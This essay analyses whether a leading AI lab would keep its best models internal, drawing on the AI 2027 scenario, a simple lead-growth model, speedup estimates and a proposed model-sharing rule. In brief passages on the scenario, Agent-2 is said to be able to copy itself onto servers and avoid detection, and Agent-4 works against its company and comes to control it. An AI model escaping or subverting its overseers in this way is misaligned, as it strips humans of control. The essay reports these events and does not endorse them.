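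| Late 2026 | Agent-1 | Not given | They seem to be catching up | Release Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | China's DeepCent was six months behind in mid-2026 | Keep Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | DeepCent has stolen Agent-2 | Keep Agent-3 |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 in June | American rivals sell models close to Agent-2 | Release Agent-3-mini, keep Agent-3 |
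| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | DeepCent is two months behind | Keep Agent-4 |

Each release in the table comes when rivals have caught up with OpenBrain's public model or seem about to. OpenBrain's official reason for not releasing Agent-2 is that the model is dangerous, since it could probably break into servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. AI 2027 adds that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research.

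In AI 2027, OpenBrain's customers can buy only versions of Agent-1 by July 2027, while its American rivals sell something close to Agent-2. OpenBrain's public products are therefore behind its rivals', even though its internal models are about six months ahead. It responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that still beats every rival product. OpenAI did much the same when it launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 while still testing GPT-4. So even in this scenario the leader still faces public competition, but automated research lets it compete without selling its best model.

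Calendar months can also understate a lead once research speeds up. In August DeepCent is two months behind, but OpenBrain's research speed has risen since June from 10 to 25 times the ordinary rate. OpenBrain has therefore made between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress on algorithms in those two months. DeepCent works at 10 times the ordinary rate, so it would need up to five months to make the same progress.

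In the first of *AI 2027*'s two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that the model is working against the company. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain uses internally in November 2027, offers to senior officials in December and releases to the public in mid-2028. No rival forces the public release, but by then Agent-5 controls most of what OpenBrain does, so the release is weak evidence of what a company would choose for itself.

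In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer model that makes research 20 times faster, rather than 70. DeepCent starts to catch up, so in November 2027 the US government makes the trailing American labs sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain and DeepCent are level by December, but the extra chips slowly put OpenBrain ahead again. By then AI systems do all the research in both countries, so clever human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

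### How the forecast compares with 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same authors, reports that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. It calculates that, at that rate, the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. The authors expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, leaving aside any speed-up from automated research. Coding agents then improved faster in early 2026 than the authors had expected.

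The scenario could still be right about incentives even if its timeline is late, but the grading doesn't test OpenBrain's release decisions. The important decisions begin in January 2027, when Agent-2 triples the speed of research. No real lab has reported an overall speed-up that large. The scenario also has a single clear leader, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few points of each other in November 2026.

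### When a lead grows by itself

A simple model, with invented numbers and no published source, shows what a leader would need in order to escape. Let G be its private lead, in months of progress at the rivals' normal pace. The leader's better models add bG to its research speed, so it makes 1 + bG months of progress each month. Rivals make one month of progress by themselves and also close a share d of the gap by copying, hiring and reading the leader's publications. The lead then changes each month by

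(b − d) × G,

and after t months it is

starting lead × e^((b − d)t).

The lead grows only if b is greater than d. If d is 0.10 and b is 0.05, it halves in about 14 months. If b is 0.15, it doubles in about 14 months. Starting from three months, a typical public lead, the results are:

| b | Leader's extra speed at the start | Lead after 12 months | Lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 1.6 months | 0.9 months |
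| 0.10 | 30% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5.5 months | 10 months |

Even a growing lead takes a long time to remove the pressure to release. In the earlier example of two labs racing to launch, the pressure disappeared at a lead of about 12 months. A three-month lead that doubles every 14 months takes 28 months to reach that size. Until then, the leader still has to compete through public releases, as OpenBrain does with its smaller models.

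Leads can also get longer before b exceeds d. Suppose a lab has more chips than its rivals and would make 0.3 months of extra progress a month even if their models were equally good. Its lead settles at 0.3 / (d − b) months. If d is 0.10, that is three months when b is zero, six when b is 0.05, and 15 when b is 0.08. A lab could therefore have a decisive lead without ever reaching the point at which the lead grows by itself.

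The formula eventually stops holding, because a real lab runs short of chips, data or easy improvements, and b falls. It also only multiplies the lab's existing lead. If rivals have nearly equal private models and the true lead is three weeks, doubling it in 14 months gives the lab only six weeks.

To escape its rivals, a leader therefore needs a model that greatly speeds up research, and the rivals must lack similar models and learn slowly from the leader. The leader also needs enough computing capacity without new sales, and it has to know that its lead is real before it can safely give up customers.

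### What a release does to the lead

The leader's extra speed in the model comes from having better tools than its rivals. Once rivals can buy the leader's best AI model, most of that advantage disappears. Serving customers also takes chips away from the leader's own research agents. Both effects lower b, while distillation raises d.

Suppose b is 0.12 and d is 0.08 if the leader keeps its model to itself, and b is 0.04 and d is 0.12 if it sells access. Over a year, a three-month lead would grow to 4.8 months if the lab keeps the model and shrink to 1.1 months if it sells. Keeping the model would therefore leave the lab with 3.7 more months of lead than selling, but it would lose a year's sales.

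That comparison leaves out what the lab can do with the money. If it spends its revenue on chips, its research speeds up. To make selling as good for the lead as keeping the model, the added speed s has to satisfy

s + (0.04 − 0.12)G = (0.12 − 0.08)G,

which gives s = 0.12G. At a lead of three months, the chips bought with sales revenue would have to add 36% of the normal research speed. At 12 months, they would have to add 144%. So a larger lead makes it harder for sales to pay for the advantage they give away, and this gives a far-ahead leader a reason to withhold that has nothing to do with losing customers.

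A lab can also earn part of the revenue from a full release while protecting part of its lead. It can sell a smaller model than its best, as OpenBrain does, or a specialized one that is of little use for AI research. It can also limit how much each customer uses, which matters if research takes thousands of agents running all day.

### How much faster better models make research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure the speed of research. If that 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research overall would go about 35% faster. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the actual speedup could be larger.

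The most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up research overall is still Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview less than doubled the company's rate of progress. A rival with a slightly weaker model would get most of the same speedup, so Anthropic's speed advantage over that rival would be much smaller than a doubling.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the effect would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without additional staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

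return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

They put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady, because improvements get harder to find. They put the last quantity at 6.5, using Epoch AI's index and measuring efficiency on a logarithmic scale. The condition is then met if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

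Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful whether AI made programmers faster at all. A 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about a factor of four, which is also what Anthropic staff estimate they gain from Mythos Preview.

Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of four is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers that they cite found a factor of 1.4 to 2. They also combine a gain from Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8, which was probably a weaker model. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the figure for the latest models may be closer to 15% than the average is.

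Their figure also gives a rough value for b. At 14 points a year, a three-month lead is about 3.5 points. If each point adds 9% to research effort, the leader's models would give it about 35% more research effort than its rival. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress and computing for the rest, so the leader would advance about 17% faster, which makes b about 0.06. At 15% a point, b would be about 0.10. Both values rest on the generous assumption that algorithms improve faster in proportion to research effort.

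Nobody has measured d, but if rivals close even a tenth of the gap each month, a b of 0.06 is too low for escape. The 15% threshold is for self-sustaining acceleration, so it doesn't tell us whether a leader would escape. Progress could accelerate at every lab at once without any of them escaping, and a single lab could escape without self-sustaining acceleration if rivals learned from it slowly enough.

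Labs appear to rely on AI much more than they did. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that internal coding agents' share of its research computing grew 100-fold in six months. The median OpenAI researcher used about $150 worth of AI a day in July 2026 and $600 worth in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that this was because staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra. Astra's higher price could explain much of the rise.

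Some evidence also suggests that AI is improving at research judgment, which is harder to automate than coding. In an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. But models still have low success rates on complex debugging in published tests.

In a note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, two of the economists call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the least certain part of their analysis and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The evidence so far suggests that no leader has escaped its rivals, but it is too weak to rule out that the next generation of models could make this possible.

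### Limits on chips, data and skills

A leader with plenty of AI researchers may still be short of computing power. Labs have to test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs using the rest. If the chips needed for experiments are scarce, a thousand extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for them.

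Training the final model can impose a harder limit. In an extreme example from the same paper, a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the lab gets more chips. A lab in this position could have brilliant private research and no better model to show for it.

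AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing. If AI agents make one of them need almost no computing, the total falls by about half. The lab gets a burst of progress, but its lead then stops growing unless agents can also improve the other step. The supply of high-quality training data could impose a similar limit.

*AI 2027* already allows for such limits. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its research on algorithms goes only four times faster. When DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2, it advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. *AI 2027* still predicts enormous acceleration, because by September 2027 OpenBrain has a very large number of AI researchers that are better than any human.

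*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to more tasks quickly enough. In the paper's simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Part of the effect comes from higher economic output, which pays for more research. A lab that sold nothing could benefit from that output only through investors or a government, so the result supports withholding models less strongly than it supports automating research.

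A lab's private speedup might also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimizing code and proving theorems, before it improves as much at other work. A lab could then extend its lead in AI research while its rivals sold products just as good for lawyers or designers. To earn money from those customers, it would still need to compete for them.

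### The fast follower

Automated research may help rivals as much as the leader. Suppose a lab uses its sixth model to build a seventh, uses the seventh to build an eighth, and then sells access to the eighth. A rival can now use the eighth model to build a ninth, just as the leader can. If each generation costs $10 billion, the leader has spent $20 billion on the seventh and eighth, while the rival has paid only for access.

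In this case, b falls to almost zero when the leader sells the model. This is a serious objection to the idea that automated research secures a lead. It gets stronger as models do more of the research, because rivals can rent a model the leader sells but can't easily buy the knowledge of its human experts.

The follower's position is weaker than the example suggests. It can use the eighth model but does not get its parameters, its training data or the leader's unpublished methods. It pays customer prices for every research agent it runs, while the leader pays only the running cost. If the follower has fewer chips, it needs longer to train the ninth model, even with the same help from the eighth.

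The leader can also try to exclude rivals. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI staff were using Claude's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5. Such bans are hard to enforce when rivals can buy access through resellers, as Anthropic says Chinese labs have done. The only reliable defense is to keep the best model internal, so the threat from a fast follower is also the best reason to withhold it. A follower can't use the eighth model if the leader never sells it, but the leader then needs another source of money.

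Theft would remove even that defense. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 about a month after OpenBrain decides not to release it. Methods are also hard to keep secret, because employees of different labs live together and go to the same parties.

### Training a successor or serving the world

In January 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen went further and argued that much of the value of a reasoning model such as o1 comes from producing training data for its successor. The model works on difficult problems, and the lab uses its correct solutions to train a better model that reaches them more directly. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released its expensive o1-pro instead of using the computing power to prepare the next model.

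OpenBrain follows this plan. Three of its data centers run copies of Agent-2 to produce training data, and two more use the data to improve it. The plan is plausible, since DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models. But a lab can sell a model and still use it to produce data. Gwern's argument for withholding depends on chips being so scarce that the lab has to choose between the two, and on the next model being worth more than the lost sales. OpenAI sold o1-pro, so it evidently judged the sales worth the computing power.

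Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued nearly the opposite in 2025, that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work throughout the economy and only a small part from research and development. A model that can do everything an AI researcher does can probably do many other jobs. The better it gets at replacing researchers, the more profit a lab gives up by not selling it. In the earlier release condition, progress that raises K (the profit from internal use) may raise R (the profit from selling) by more.

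This is the strongest commercial reason to expect releases even from a lab with a long lead. A leader whose lead is growing might still delay, because it can sell later with less competition. If the lead is shrinking, the lab has to sell now or share the market, and current estimates of b suggest that most leaders are in this position. A lab might also keep a model to itself when the model is worth far more to the whole economy than in research, if competition would leave the lab with only a small part of that economic value.

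Either plan requires chips and the money to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance more of the labs' spending than customers do. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing alone. So a lab can do without new sales for a while if investors believe in its lead. But Anthropic's shortage of capacity for Fable 5 suggests that even a leading lab does not have enough chips for both customers and research.

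### Whether the lead is real

Investors can finance a lab with no products. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They said the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. It raised $1 billion within three months.

Safe Superintelligence was free from pressure to match its rivals' products because its investors funded it on their confidence in its founders. It had released no model for outsiders to test, so this freedom did not depend on a known lead. A lab can therefore avoid pressure from customers for a time without being ahead, but it may also find out very late that it is behind.

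An established lab can see its own research accelerate, but not its rivals'. *AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain's American competitors lack a model like Agent-3. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that America's major labs have all begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering, and predicts that each lab's AI workforce will grow to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If that is right, a lab that doubles its research speed should expect its rivals to have done much the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models with strong mathematical results in autumn 2026, which fits this view better than one lab being far ahead.

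Overestimating its lead would be expensive for a lab. Suppose a lab believes it is 12 months ahead when its true lead is two, and stops releasing new models. Two months later, its rivals launch an equal model and customers start to leave. The lab can still release its own model, but it has lost two months of sales for a small gain in research. It loses much more if customers it turned away have signed long contracts with a rival or built their software around the rival's product.

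One proposal would remove much of the advantage of keeping a model private by requiring any lab that uses a new model for its own work to offer it to researchers at rival labs. If one lab had the best coding model and another had better scientific data, the second could combine that model with its data to build the best model for science. Each lab would gain less from automating research because its competitors would share the benefit. In the growth model, b would be close to zero for every lab.

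The rule would also show each lab how far ahead its rivals were, and give outside researchers more chances to find dangerous behavior. It would probably increase releases, since a lab that has to give its model to competitors has little commercial reason to keep it from ordinary customers. The danger of misuse would still be a reason to withhold it.

In the short run, the rule would speed up AI progress by helping the labs that are behind. Labs could get around it by offering rivals a weakened model or charging them an extreme price. A regulator would have to compare the model that rivals receive with the one that the lab's own staff use, but a lab running thousands of agents may be using several versions at once.
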